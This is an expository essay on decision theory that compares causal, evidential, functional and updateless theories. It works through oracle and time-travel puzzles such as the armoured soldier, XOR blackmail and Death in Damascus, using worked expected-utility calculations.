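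| What he actually does | Value of buying | Value of not buying |
|---|---|---|
| Buys and survives | 100 | 20 |
| Does not buy and survives | 90 | 110 |

Let c be his credence that he will buy. The expected utilities are:

Buying: 100c + 90(1 − c) = 90 + 10c

Not buying: 20c + 110(1 − c) = 110 − 90c

These are equal when c is 1/5. CDT recommends buying the armour if the soldier thinks there is more than a 20% chance that he will buy it, and keeping his savings if he thinks the chance is lower. So CDT recommends whichever act he confidently expects to perform.

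Rabinowicz had reached the same kind of result in his reply to Lewis. He first thought that the soldier should obviously still buy the armour. Then he noticed that the report makes the soldier certain that whichever act he is going to choose will turn out well, while the other act might have killed him. In his example, armour raises the chance of surviving from one third to two thirds, and CDT recommends buying it if the soldier's credence that he will buy it is above 13/30, or about 43%.

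Rabinowicz admitted that it seems very strange for the rationality of an act to depend on how likely the agent thinks he is to perform it. He told Lewis that if decision theory should always ignore an agent's credences about his own acts, Lewis was right that the theory doesn't apply to this case. If Price is right that a deliberating agent has no such credences, c has no value and the formulas above can't be used to choose an act.

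### The report as evidence about what he will do

Hearing that he will survive should raise the soldier's credence that he will buy armour, because men with armour survive much more often than men without it. Suppose he initially thought he was equally likely to buy it or not. The probability that he would buy it and survive was then 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability that he would survive without buying it was 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Given that he survives, the probability that he buys is 0.45 ÷ 0.50, or 90%. With c at 90%, buying is worth 99 and not buying is worth 29.

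Rabinowicz makes this point with his own figures. With Gallow's figures, the soldier's credence in buying ends up above 20% as long as it was above 1/37, or about 2.7%, before he heard the report. CDT's advice still depends on what he expects to do, but it will usually be to buy the armour if he was seriously considering it. The result is less reassuring than it looks, because under CDT a soldier who had already dismissed the armour can go on dismissing it.

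Rabinowicz points out that EDT's advice relies on the soldier being certain that he will survive. If the savings are valuable enough, a tiny doubt need not change the advice, but a larger, still small, doubt can. Suppose, for example, that the oracle gives a false report 2% of the time, whatever the true outcome is. After hearing that he will survive, the soldier should give survival a probability of about 99.8% if he buys the armour and 84.5% if he doesn't. By EDT's formula, buying is then worth about 99.8 and not buying about 94.5, so he should buy.

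The second probability falls so far because survival without armour is rare. Out of 1,000 men who hear a report and go without armour, 100 survive, and 98 of them are told that they will. The other 900 die, and 18 of them are also told that they will survive. With these figures, EDT recommends armour once the oracle is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. Most soldiers would doubt even a trusted source at least that much, so evidential and causal theorists would often agree that they should buy armour.

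### "I will survive whatever I do"

A soldier who is certain of the report may still feel that armour is pointless because he will survive anyway. In *On Fate*, Cicero discusses an ancient version of this thought, called the *Idle Argument*. If a sick man is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, and if he is fated not to recover, he won't recover either way. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

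The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected this argument because he thought some events are fated together. Laius may be fated to have a son, but he cannot be fated to have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman. Similarly, if a man is fated to recover by calling a doctor, calling the doctor is as much a part of his fate as recovering.

The philosopher Michael Dummett discussed a version of this argument from the bombing of London in a 1964 paper. In this version, either a bomb will kill you tonight or it won't. If it will, any precautions you take will fail, and if it won't, they are unnecessary, so you may as well stay out of the shelter. Dummett argued that the mistake lies in the word "if". Given that you will not be killed, it follows, in a weak sense of "if", that you will not be killed if you take no precautions. But this rules out only your taking no precautions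 *and* being killed. To show that precautions make no difference, you would need a stronger statement about what would happen without them, which doesn't follow from the fact that you will live.

Unlike the Londoner, the soldier knows that he will survive, so he can drop the half of the argument about dying. He is entitled to say "If I don't buy the armour, I will survive", as long as he would still be certain of the report after deciding not to buy. But he is not entitled to say "I will survive whatever I do" in the sense that he would survive under either choice, because if he is going to buy the armour, he would probably have died without it.

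Gallow suggests imagining a friend in the soldier's place. If the friend buys the armour and comes home, the armour very likely saved his life, and it would be wrong to tell him that he wasted his money. If he keeps his savings and comes home, he did well to keep them. Gallow concludes that people who cannot control what they have reason to believe about an outcome easily infer that they cannot control the outcome itself. The soldier will be certain of surviving whatever he decides, but his decision can still keep him alive.

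This answers the fatalist without refuting EDT. An evidential theorist can agree that armour saves lives and that the soldier may owe his survival to it. She still recommends keeping the savings because, once he is certain he will survive, news that he kept them is better than news that he spent them.

### When the expected act is always the worse one

Once the soldier has decided, CDT at least gives him no reason to change his mind, because it endorses whichever act he is confident he will perform. In a case that Gallow calls CHOOSING THE CHANCES, CDT instead rejects whichever act the agent expects to perform.

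The agent must flip one of two coins. The black coin lands heads two thirds of the time, and the white coin lands tails two thirds of the time. If she flips the black coin, she wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. If she flips the white coin, she neither wins nor loses anything. The oracle tells her that the coin she flips will land tails.

If she flips the black coin, she loses $90 and would have done better with the white one. But if she flips the white coin, the oracle's report was about that coin, and she has learned nothing about how the black one would have landed. Flipping the black coin would have given her a two-thirds chance of winning $90 and a one-third chance of losing $90, which is worth $30 on average. Let c now be her credence that she will flip the black coin. The expected utility of flipping it is:

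−$90c + $30(1 − c) = $30 − $120c

Flipping the white coin is always worth $0, so CDT's advice changes when c is 1/4. According to CDT, an agent who is confident that she will flip the white coin should flip the black one, and an agent who is confident that she will flip the black coin should flip the white one. According to EDT, she should always flip the white coin, because flipping the black one is certain to lose $90.

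Gallow thinks that anyone who says she should obviously avoid the bet because the coin will land tails anyway is making the soldier's mistake. She knows that the coin she flips will land tails, but she does not know that the black coin would land tails if she flipped it. Even so, as long as the report is true, nobody who hears it and flips the black coin gets the $90.

The soldier would face the same difficulty if the oracle told him that he will die. If he keeps his savings and dies, armour would have given him a 90% chance of living. If he buys armour and dies, it was wasted. By Gallow's method, with the same figures, buying is worth 90(1 − c) and not buying is worth 10 + 10c, where c is his credence that he will buy. CDT therefore recommends buying if c is below 80% and keeping his savings if it is above. A soldier told he will survive can settle on either act, but one told he will die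 finds that CDT stops recommending each act once he expects to perform it.

### Four answers about the armour

Price holds that an agent with news from the future should follow the evidence, which suggests that a soldier who is certain he will survive should keep his savings rather than buy armour. Given his certainty, buying armour makes no difference to the probability of his survival. EviCausalism makes causal dependence follow the evidence, so it implies that his survival no longer depends on the armour, even though the armour still stops the arrows. Price could avoid this odd result by keeping the ordinary notion of causation and allowing an exception to causal decision theory.

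Effingham's general view also suggests that the soldier should refuse the armour. As Bourne and Caddick Bourne describe it, he thinks time travel can give a causal theorist causal reasons to do what an evidential theorist would do. However, his argument about PLAGUE relied on one of the outcomes being impossible. The soldier could refuse the armour and die, since in that case nobody would have brought back a true report of his survival. Someone who accepts Effingham's argument about the virus could therefore still tell the soldier to buy the armour.

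According to Gallow, Adam Bales argues that the case is no problem for CDT, because a causal theorist can get whichever verdict she likes by choosing a suitable theory of what would happen under each act. If she uses only the ordinary chances, buying is worth 90 and not buying is worth 20, and the report makes no difference. Rabinowicz notes that Lewis's formula would recommend keeping the savings, if he had been willing to apply it here.

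Gallow replies that, on the versions of CDT with a fixed verdict about the armour, the agent should also buy the losing ticket in FOREKNOWN LOSS. This is a good objection to using only the chances, but it doesn't seem to work against the version of Lewis's formula that Rabinowicz describes, which uses everything the agent knows. On that version, the soldier keeps his savings and the ticket is worth −$50. That version's weakness is that it gives the soldier the same values as EDT does. If he is certain how the chances depend on his act, there is only one hypothesis K to consider, and the formula no longer distinguishes what the armour does from what it is evidence for.

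Gallow thinks the soldier should buy the armour, however likely the soldier thinks he is to buy it. He accepts CDT's account of what each act is worth in each situation, but not its advice, which changes with that likelihood, and he defends a revised theory elsewhere. One possible reason to agree with him is that a soldier who buys gains much more from his choice than one who doesn't. On Gallow's figures, a soldier who buys does better by 80, since buying was worth 100 and not buying would have been worth 20. A soldier who keeps his savings also does better than he would have by buying, but only by 20.

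### An oracle that always reports the outcome

These calculations all leave out what the soldier would have heard if he had been a different kind of person. Suppose an oracle visits every soldier before he decides and always truthfully reports whether he will survive. The soldier can then choose a policy for responding to each possible report.

We can model his luck in the battle as a number u drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. He survives without armour if u is below 0.1 and with armour if u is below 0.9, so his chances of survival are the same as before. In 10% of draws he lives whether or not he has armour, in 80% he lives only if he has it, and in 10% he dies either way.

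| If he hears "survive" | If he hears "die" | u below 0.1 | u from 0.1 to 0.9 | u above 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | Buy | 100 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Don't buy | Don't buy | 110 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Don't buy | Buy | 110 | No consistent history | 0 | 55 over the other draws |
| Buy | Don't buy | 100 | 100 or 10 | 10 | 19 to 91 |

A soldier who conditions on each report and maximises expected utility never buys armour. If he hears that he will survive, keeping his savings is worth 110 and buying is worth 100. If he hears that he will die, keeping them is worth 10 and buying is worth 0. Not buying leaves him 10 better off after either report, but his policy averages only 20, while a soldier who ignores the oracle and always buys averages 90.

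About 900 out of 1,000 soldiers who always buy armour hear that they will survive, compared with only about 100 out of 1,000 who never buy it. Among the soldiers who hear good news, those without armour are each better off by 10, but most soldiers who never buy armour hear bad news.

The third policy, buying armour only after hearing "die", makes either report false in the middle 80% of draws. If the soldier hears that he will survive, he goes without armour and dies, and if he hears that he will die, he buys armour and survives. An oracle that always speaks and is always right therefore cannot exist for this soldier unless something else changes, such as his luck or his ability to keep to his policy. Price, drawing on Dummett, makes the related point that if somebody claims to know in advance what an agent's choice will bring about, the agent may be able to choose in a way that proves the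 claim false.

The fourth policy, buying only after hearing "survive", has the opposite problem, because two histories are consistent in the middle draws. The soldier can hear "survive", buy the armour and live because of it, or he can hear that he will die, go without it and die. If the good history always occurs, the policy averages 91, slightly better than always buying because he saves his money in the draws where armour could not have helped. If the bad one always occurs, it averages 19. With equal weights it averages 55, and it is better than always buying only if the good history has a weight above 71/72, or about 98.6%. The story doesn't include weights for the two histories, and the soldier would need a very good reason to give the good one that much weight.

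Unless he has such a reason, updateless decision theory recommends always buying armour. A causal theorist who could commit to a policy in advance would also prefer always buying to never buying, because the policy affects the report through ordinary causation. Armour keeps the soldier alive, and his being alive causes the report.

This gives the soldier a better reason to keep to his policy than the agent with Newcomb's transparent boxes has, since she gets nothing new by leaving the $1,000 behind. When the soldier buys armour after hearing that he will survive, the armour may be what saves him. A committed evidential theorist can still reply that he is certain of surviving and should now save his money. The averages over all the draws do not show that this reply is wrong for a soldier who has already heard the report.

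The model also changes CDT's calculation slightly. Because u doesn't depend on what the soldier does, if he survives without armour, he would certainly have survived with it. Gallow's figures allow a 10% chance that he would have died with it, as if u were drawn again when he put the armour on. If u is held fixed, buying is always worth 100 after a report of survival. CDT's recommendation still depends on the soldier's credence that he will buy, but CDT now recommends buying if that credence is above about 11%, rather than 20%.

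### An oracle that sometimes stays silent

The calculation depends heavily on the oracle speaking to every soldier. Suppose instead that the oracle never foretells a death, and tells only one in ten of the soldiers who will survive that they will. Suppose also that a soldier buys armour unless he is told he will survive.

In the middle draws, the oracle cannot tell him he will survive, because he would then go without armour and die, making the prediction false. But the oracle can stay silent, in which case he buys the armour and lives, with no contradiction. He can be told he will survive only if u is below 0.1, when he doesn't need armour. For a soldier with this policy, "You will survive" therefore means that he would survive without armour, and he is right to save his money when he hears it.

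If u is still equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, his policy averages 90.1, slightly better than the 90 for always buying. But if we condition on consistency, as in the grandfather case, his average falls to about 89.2. The middle draws become a little less likely, because in one case out of ten the oracle would have brought news that led to a contradiction, and he would have lived in most of these middle draws. Which policy is better therefore depends on how the world avoids inconsistent histories, though the difference is small.

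In Lewis's letter, the soldier has excellent reasons to trust the news. But Lewis does not specify whether someone would also have told him if he were going to die, or whether the news could have reached him if he were the kind of man who would respond by going without armour.

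## A warning from the future that your own act could explain away

By buying armour, the soldier helps to make the good news he has heard come true. Someone who has heard bad news might instead try to give it an innocent explanation. In a case that Nikk Effingham calls WAR, his future self appears, dying of radiation sickness, and reports that a nuclear war will kill everyone. Somebody who has heard the report could take the younger Nikk, who is still healthy, torture or hypnotise him until he believed that a war had taken place, poison him with polonium and send him back in time. The report would then have come from a deluded man, and everyone else could live. According to Bourne and Caddick Bourne, Effingham thinks it would be rational to do this.

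Nacho Vigalondo's film *Timecrimes* (2007) involves a similar trick. Hector sees a short-haired woman's body and believes he has frightened his wife into falling off their roof. He travels back in time, cuts off another woman's hair and chases her onto the roof, so that the body he saw was hers. An essay on the film, also called *Timecrimes*, concludes that a traveller in a self-consistent loop cannot change what he perceived but can always turn out to have misinterpreted it. The more he notices, the less he can rearrange on a later trip. Hector could substitute one victim for another partly because he never examined the body closely. The report in WAR would also be harder to fake if Nikk had brought photographs of the ruins.

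Lewis accused evidential theorists of managing the news, but these agents also influence the source of the news. Bourne and Caddick Bourne observe that the usual distinction between improving one's evidence and influencing the events behind it seems to disappear here. However, the only clear effect of poisoning Nikk is his report, which doesn't settle whether the poisoning also helps to prevent a war.

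### One thumb and a statue

Effingham also discusses THUMBS, a case he takes from Daniel Nolan. An agent travels back to an archaeological dig where people keep whatever they find. She wants a certain statue more than she wants her thumb. She reads in the aged remains of tomorrow's newspaper that a person with one thumb will find the statue. The newspaper is probably but not certainly accurate. Everyone else at the dig seems to have both thumbs, but she has hedge clippers and could cut off one of her own.

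EDT recommends using the clippers, because she is unlikely to be the person in the report if she has two thumbs. CDT would ordinarily recommend against it, since losing a thumb does not help anyone dig. Effingham thinks causal theorists should use the clippers too. He thinks that finding the statue can depend on losing a thumb, and that peace can depend on poisoning Nikk, just as the virus in PLAGUE could depend on a trick with no physical connection to it.

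Causal and evidential theorists would then do the same thing for different reasons. Bourne and Caddick Bourne explain that a causal theorist could say she cut off her thumb to get the statue, while an evidential theorist should say only that she cut it off given that the finder has one thumb.

They reply that Effingham's argument supplies only half of the dependence a causal theorist needs. If we hold fixed that a one-thumbed person finds the statue, then an agent would not find it if she kept both thumbs. But it must also be true that she *would* find it if she cut one off, and nothing guarantees this. Somebody else might lose a thumb and find the statue. Cutting off her own thumb would not help her search and would take time she could spend digging.

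Effingham could fill this gap by also holding fixed that everybody else has two thumbs. The agent would then be certain to find the statue if she cut off a thumb. But that fact and the original report together already entail that she finds the statue and has one thumb. Bourne and Caddick Bourne imagine her reading exactly this in a newspaper. She could be glad about the statue, sorry about the thumb and curious about how she will lose it, but she would have little reason to cut it off. She can respond to the original report in the same way, hoping that it is about her and regretting that this would mean losing a thumb. They compare this to Macbeth's thought that chance may make him king without his doing anything. They add that, on Effingham's account, the dependence may even run the other way, with her diligent search causing the accident in which she loses her thumb.

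They think the same reply works for WAR. If we hold Nikk's report fixed and nobody fakes it, there must be a war. But faking it does not guarantee peace, since a war could still break out after he leaves. However, WAR seems somewhat better for Effingham than THUMBS. Any one digger in THUMBS is unlikely to find the statue, whereas an agent who faked the report in WAR could reasonably expect peace, because most years pass without a nuclear war.

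Whether she should poison Nikk depends on what she holds fixed. In Effingham's reasoning, she holds the report fixed and considers what could have produced it. Under the principle of causal independence that Gallow defends, she should hold fixed whatever her act does not causally affect. Poisoning Nikk causes the report but has no effect on the governments that might start a war, so she should hold fixed whether there will be a war and let the report vary. If she poisons him and there is no war, then without the poisoning there would have been no war and no report. If she poisons him and there is a war, it would have happened anyway. In both cases she has harmed him without preventing a war, so CDT recommends not poisoning him.

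### Looking foolish without being irrational

Suppose two agents read the newspaper at the dig. One cuts off a thumb and finds the statue, and the other keeps both thumbs and finds nothing. Bourne and Caddick Bourne imagine the finder asking why, if the other agent is so clever, she isn't the one in the newspaper. The other agent replies that the finder could have kept both thumbs and still had the statue, and that cutting off her own thumb would not have got her the statue. One-boxers and two-boxers have the same argument, and Bourne and Caddick Bourne conclude that time travel adds nothing special to it.

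They say such arguments never end because each side can make the other look absurd without showing that she is irrational. They give the example of a person who rejects superstition and walks under a ladder against a friend's advice. She immediately trips, loses her keys down a drain and sees a car crush her hat. She made no mistake, but her sensible choice has helped to make her friend look right. She also looks as if she is being punished for her good sense, or getting what she deserves for being smug.

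Newcomb's problem makes both the two-boxer and the one-boxer look absurd, which rarely happens to anyone in ordinary life. The two-boxer seems too stubborn to accept a million, and the one-boxer seems to have refused a free thousand. Bourne and Caddick Bourne call this a matter of aesthetics, like finding something comic or tragic, and deny that such cases can test a theory of rational choice. They also allow an agent to act out of character when she cannot bear to look absurd. A two-boxer who took only one box for that reason would not have to give up her theory.

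This describes the exchange of taunts well, but it is less helpful to the agent holding the clippers. She will end up with one thumb or two, however she looks at it, and she wants to know whether cutting one off improves her prospects. In WAR, much of the harm from the choice falls on Nikk, so a bad argument for torturing and poisoning him could have serious consequences.

### Paying $90 for a sticker

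In STICKER, Gallow's case of the Christmas gifts, the oracle has announced that the gift the agent puts a decorative sticker on contains the toy. Gallow learnt of cases like this from the philosopher Roberts, who argues that the agent can rationally put the sticker on her own gift to get the toy. Roberts concludes that doing so causes Santa to have put the toy there. Gallow assumes there is no such backward influence, so the sticker affects only what the oracle announces.

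Hitchcock's rule makes the sticker matter without backward influence. Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* builds on a proposal by Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour to understand CDT in terms of interventions. An *intervention* sets one part of a causal model from outside, ignoring its usual causes, and follows the effects. Under Hitchcock's rule, as Gallow presents it, the agent first imagines intervening on her own act, then discards the possibilities that the oracle's news excludes.

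As before, the toy is worth 100 to the agent and coal is worth 0. Before she hears from the oracle, she thinks each gift is equally likely to contain the toy. If she imagines putting the sticker on her own gift, there is still a 50% chance that it contains the toy. She then takes account of the announcement that the gift with the sticker contains the toy. This rules out coal in her own gift, so the act is worth 100. If she instead imagines putting the sticker on her sister's gift, the announcement rules out the toy in her own, so that act is worth 0.

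Under ordinary CDT, she takes the announcement into account before she imagines an act. If she was initially equally likely to put the sticker on either gift, the announcement leaves two equally likely possibilities: the toy and the sticker are both on her side, or both on her sister's. She then imagines moving the sticker while the toy stays where it is.

| | Sticker on her own gift | Sticker on her sister's gift |
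|---|---|---|
| CDT: take account of the oracle's news, then imagine the act | 50 | 50 |
| Hitchcock: imagine the act, then take account of the news | 100 | 0 |

Gallow objects by changing who places the sticker. The sister wants the agent to have the toy and values that at $100, but she must pay $90 to put the sticker on the agent's gift. The agent has looked inside the gifts and seen that she already has the toy. Under Hitchcock's rule, the sister should pay. The agent can see that this wastes $90, because she would still have the toy if her sister kept the money.

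A defender of the rule could answer that, as long as the oracle is right, a sister who pays for a sticker always finds the toy where she wanted it. But everyone who pays extra for Lefty finds $100 inside, and a causal theorist thinks the extra payment is wasted there too. Gallow, however, describes Hitchcock as an evidentialist who believes that free choices come from an uncaused will, and who would therefore not accept the lesson Gallow draws from Lefty and Righty.

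Hitchcock's rule also seems to support Effingham about WAR. If the agent first imagines faking the report, her faking explains it, so war is only as likely as usual. If she first imagines leaving Nikk alone, the report can only have come from a war. Faking the report therefore looks much better, even though the rule does not require that doing so affect whether there is a war.

### A letter about termites

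A case from the literature on functional decision theory removes the time travel but keeps the disaster that the agent cannot affect. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor, who has a reputation for honesty, finds out whether the rumour is true. The predictor also forecasts what she would do on receiving a certain letter, and sends it only if exactly one of the following is true:

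- She has no termites and will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- She has termites and will not pay.

She receives the letter, which explains this arrangement. The case is called *XOR blackmail*, after the logical term for "exactly one of these is true".

EDT recommends paying because, given that the letter is truthful, paying means that she has no termites and loses $1,000, whereas refusing means that she has them and loses $1,000,000. CDT recommends refusing, because paying doesn't affect whether she has termites. FDT also recommends refusing, because if her decision function returned "pay", the predictor would have sent the letter in different circumstances, but the house would be just as likely to have termites.

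The cost of each policy is easy to work out if the chance of termites is 1% and the predictor is always right.

| Policy for the letter | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing | $10,000 |

Paying costs $990 more on average, which is 99% of the $1,000 demand. The policy of paying changes who receives letters but doesn't spare anyone the termites. Yudkowsky's *termite dilemma* describes how the predictor could profit by finding evidential theorists who have no termites and sending each of them a letter. The predictor could not send one to people who have no termites and would refuse to pay, because the letter would be false. People who refuse might still get a letter if they did have termites, perhaps because the predictor wanted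 to seem more credible to the evidential theorists. The letter would then be a free and reliable warning about the termites.

An evidential theorist can reply that, among people who receive letters, those who pay lose $1,000 each and those who refuse lose $1,000,000 each. About 990 out of 1,000 payers receive the letter, compared with about 10 out of 1,000 refusers. This comparison is accurate, but it leaves out the 10 payers who have termites and received no letter, and the 990 refusers who lost nothing. EDT itself favours refusing if the homeowner can commit to a policy before any letter arrives. She should then be willing to pay up to $990 to make sure she does not follow EDT's advice later.

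Soares and Levinstein chose this case over the smoking gene because the tickle defence does not help here. Even if an evidential theorist knows all her desires, and knows that she is going to pay, the letter still makes paying good news. Soares and Levinstein call the correlation between paying and having no termites spurious.

Price's test is whether a correlation would survive if a random device made the choices. If the predictor could foresee the device's results, no letter recipient who paid would have termites. But if the device gave every homeowner in a town a policy before any letters went out, those with a policy of paying would have termites as often as everyone else. The correlation appears only among recipients, because the predictor selects them to produce it. On Price's own definition, a homeowner who has received the letter could apparently prevent termites by paying, which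 seems a serious difficulty for EviCausalism.

Hitchcock's rule has a different problem, which is that its recommendation depends on who sent the letter. A predictor infers what the homeowner will do, so the predictor's letter is ordinary evidence. If she takes account of it before imagining her act, she should refuse to pay. If an oracle who had seen the future sent the same letter, it would count as foreknowledge. She would then imagine paying, take account of the letter afterwards and conclude that she has no termites, so the rule would recommend paying. It is hard to see why the source should matter so much when the letters are equally reliable and her payment does not affect the termites in either case.

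Yudkowsky objects to calling the case blackmail, since the predictor did not put the termites there and does not threaten to. The distinction matters because FDT also recommends refusing some ordinary blackmail. Schwarz considers somebody who could pay a blackmailer $1, once, to keep a ruinous secret, and he calls FDT's advice to refuse "insane". That dollar would buy the blackmailer's silence, whereas paying the predictor buys nothing, so someone can agree with Schwarz that the blackmailer should be paid and still refuse to pay the predictor.

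### Faking the evidence as a policy

We can test WAR in the same way with some illustrative assumptions. Suppose the chance of war is 1% whatever the agent's policy. If there is a war, a dying Nikk always travels back with a true report. If there is no war, the only possible report is one the agent has faked.

| Policy for the warning | War (1%) | No war (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave Nikk alone | Warning, then war | No warning |
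| Fake the evidence | Warning, faking, then war anyway | Either no warning, or a warning that the agent faked |

Hearing the warning means that war is certain for an agent who would leave Nikk alone, but war is much less likely for one who would fake the evidence. If the two peaceful histories in the bottom row have equal weight, the agent who would fake the evidence hears a warning in 50.5% of all cases, and hears one that is followed by war in 1% of all cases, so the chance of war given the warning is about 2%.

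But war is equally common under both policies. An agent who would fake the evidence makes the warning less informative by adding false alarms, each of which requires her to torture and poison a man. In 49.5% of all cases, she does this when there was never going to be a war. Once she has heard the warning, EDT recommends faking the evidence, because the probability of war is about 2% if she does and 100% if she doesn't. UDT recommends leaving Nikk alone, as does FDT if the war does not depend on her decision function.

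THUMBS works out similarly if her luck in the search does not depend on her thumbs. Suppose there are 100 diggers, all equally likely to find the statue, and the newspaper is always accurate. If nobody else will lose a thumb, a report about a one-thumbed finder can appear only in the 1% of cases where she was going to find the statue anyway. If she is willing to use the clippers, she may lose a thumb in those cases, and she gains nothing in the others.

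These results depend on the chance of war staying at 1% whatever her policy is. Conditioning on consistency can give a different answer. Suppose that, before we condition on consistency, a warning is as likely to be present as absent, whether or not there will be a war.

| History | Starting weight | If she would leave Nikk alone | If she would fake the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and war | 0.5% | Consistent | Consistent |
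| Warning and no war | 49.5% | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| No warning and war | 0.5% | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| No warning and no war | 49.5% | Consistent | Consistent |
| **Chance of war after rescaling** | | **1%** | **about 0.5%** |

Now faking the evidence halves the chance of war. An agent who would leave Nikk alone makes it impossible for a warning to appear in a peaceful world, which removes half of the peaceful histories, whereas an agent who would fake the evidence keeps them all. If war would kill everyone, reducing its chance by half a percentage point could matter a great deal, even though the agent would have to poison Nikk about half the time. A reader's comment on the post *Time Travel, AI and Transparent Newcomb* suggests a similar way of weighting histories, which gives less probability to anything that could produce a paradox.

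The benefit also depends on giving the warning a large starting weight. If it starts at 1% instead of 50%, the chance of war is about 0.01% whether or not your policy is to fake the evidence. Effingham's advice therefore also requires that the actual probabilities of histories come from conditioning on consistency, and that messages from the future are common before that conditioning. His argument about possible and impossible worlds does not establish either claim.

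The same weighting rule can make the sticker valuable. Gallow mentions an agent who puts the sticker on her own gift if the oracle announces that the gift with the sticker contains the toy, and on her sister's if the oracle announces that it contains coal. Either announcement comes true if the toy is in her own gift and turns out false if the toy is in her sister's. So an oracle that always makes one of these announcements, and is always right, can exist for her only if she already has the toy. Conditioning on consistency would then guarantee her the toy, although the sticker never affects what Santa packs. If the oracle can stay silent when neither announcement would be true, and the gifts keep their original chances, she gets the toy only half the time, like everyone else.

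Hector's loop raises the same question about weights. The essay *Timecrimes* points out that no ordinary series of events could have led into the loop, because Hector enters the time machine only to escape from a later version of himself. It would have been just as consistent for him to stay at home that evening, and the woman who died would have cycled past unharmed. A death is possible partly because Hector is willing to stage one to give an earlier sighting another explanation.

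## Death in Damascus, and being told what you will choose

The agents in WAR and THUMBS have news about an outcome, but nobody has told them what they will do. A different problem arises when somebody has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice, or tells her what she will choose.

The best-known case is *Death in Damascus*, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. In Gallow's version, an agent must go to either Aleppo or Damascus. Death has predicted which city she will choose and is waiting there. Her choice doesn't affect where he waits, but his predictions are extremely reliable. She wants to avoid him and otherwise doesn't mind which city she visits.

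Let living be worth 1 and dying 0, and suppose for simplicity that Death is never wrong. Going to Aleppo would save her if Death is in Damascus, so under CDT its expected utility is her credence that he is in Damascus. But he is in Damascus only if that is where she is going to go. If c is her credence that she will go to Aleppo, the expected utilities are:

Going to Aleppo: 1 − c

Going to Damascus: c

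CDT values each city at her credence that she will go to the other one. If she is 90% confident that she will go to Aleppo, then Aleppo is worth 0.1 and Damascus 0.9, so CDT recommends Damascus. If she notices herself starting to follow this advice, her credence that she will go to Damascus rises and CDT recommends Aleppo. CDT therefore recommends against whichever choice she settles on, just as it did for the soldier who was told he would die. EDT is indifferent between the cities, because going to either is equally bad news.

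Gallow thinks this is a defect in CDT, since a permissible act should not become impermissible just because someone chooses it. But he also thinks CDT is right about what each journey is worth. If the agent is on the road to Aleppo, she should believe that Damascus would have saved her life. A friend who could see where Death was waiting would not tell her that it didn't matter which city she picked. Gallow concludes that it can be rational to choose an act while confident that it is the worse one.

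### Cake in Damascus

Gallow also describes a reversed version of the case, in which the agent's fairy godmother has left a cake in the city she predicted the agent would visit. The agent now wants to match the prediction. Suppose the cake is worth 1, the godmother is never wrong, and c is the agent's credence that she will go to Aleppo. Then going to Aleppo is worth c and going to Damascus is worth 1 − c. CDT recommends whichever city the agent thinks she is more likely to visit, so once she settles on a city, CDT recommends going there.

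This seems harmless when the cakes are the same, but it can lead to a poor choice when they differ. Suppose a cake in Aleppo would be worth 2 and one in Damascus would be worth 1. Going to Aleppo is then worth 2c and going to Damascus is still worth 1 − c, so CDT recommends Damascus if c is below one third. An agent who starts out strongly expecting to go to Damascus should, according to CDT, go there for the smaller cake. She would be right to think that there is no cake in Aleppo, but only because she is not going there.

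Gallow objects that, even when the cakes are equal, CDT forbids the agent to visit the city she doesn't expect to visit, but no longer forbids it if she goes there anyway. He thinks breaking a prohibition should not make it disappear.

### Deliberating until the options are equal

Some causal theorists, including Brian Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce, respond by treating deliberation as a process. In Gallow's summary of their view, called *deliberational* CDT, an agent shouldn't act on the first utilities she calculates. She should become more inclined towards the acts that look better, update her predictions about what she will do, and recalculate until she reaches an *equilibrium*, where every act she still thinks she might perform has the same expected utility.

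Suppose that each time the agent facing Death reconsiders, she changes c by a tenth of the difference between the two utilities. If she begins at 80%, Aleppo is worth 0.2 and Damascus 0.8, so she lowers c by 6 percentage points to 74%. The difference is now 0.48, so she next lowers c to about 69%. As she continues, c approaches 50%, where both cities are worth 0.5. Joyce holds that an agent in equilibrium may pick any of the acts she still considers possible. Going to either city doesn't violate the theory, because the theory applies only to choices made in equilibrium.

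With the equal cakes, there are three equilibria. In one, c is 50% and the cities are worth the same, but if the agent leans even slightly towards Aleppo, Aleppo looks better and c rises further. In the other two, she is certain that she will go to Aleppo or certain that she will go to Damascus, and only one act remains possible. Gallow points out that deliberational CDT can therefore still demand that an agent do whatever she predicts she will do.

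In the equilibrium with Death, the agent is 50% confident that she will go to each city, and she values each journey at 0.5. Yet she is certain that she will die, because Death will be in whichever city she visits. The 0.5 comes from her 50% credence that she will go to the other city, where she would also die. Similarly, an agent in equilibrium in CHOOSING THE CHANCES may flip the black coin, even though everyone who does so after a true report loses $90.

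### Paying to toss a coin

In 2014, Arif Ahmed turned this into an objection to CDT by adding a third option. For a small fee, the agent can toss a coin to decide where she goes, and Death cannot predict how the coin will land. Suppose the fee is 0.01 on the scale where living is worth 1. If she pays, she has an even chance of avoiding Death, so paying is worth 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.49.

CDT never recommends paying. Death is in one of the two cities, so she must give at least one city a probability of 0.5 or more of being where he is. Travelling to the other city for free is then worth at least 0.5, which is more than paying is worth. This is true even if she is almost certain that she will pay and thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. But about 500 out of every 1,000 agents who pay survive, while none of those who choose a city themselves survive if Death is never wrong. EDT and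 FDT both recommend paying.

A causal theorist can answer that an agent who dies in Aleppo would have done better to go to Damascus for free than to pay for a coin that might have sent her to Aleppo anyway. This is true, but less useful than the similar argument for two-boxing, where a friend who could see into the box would always advise taking both. A friend who could see Death would recommend whichever city he wasn't in. The agent knows that one of the free journeys would save her, but she can't tell which, and her own inclination towards one city is evidence that Death is there.

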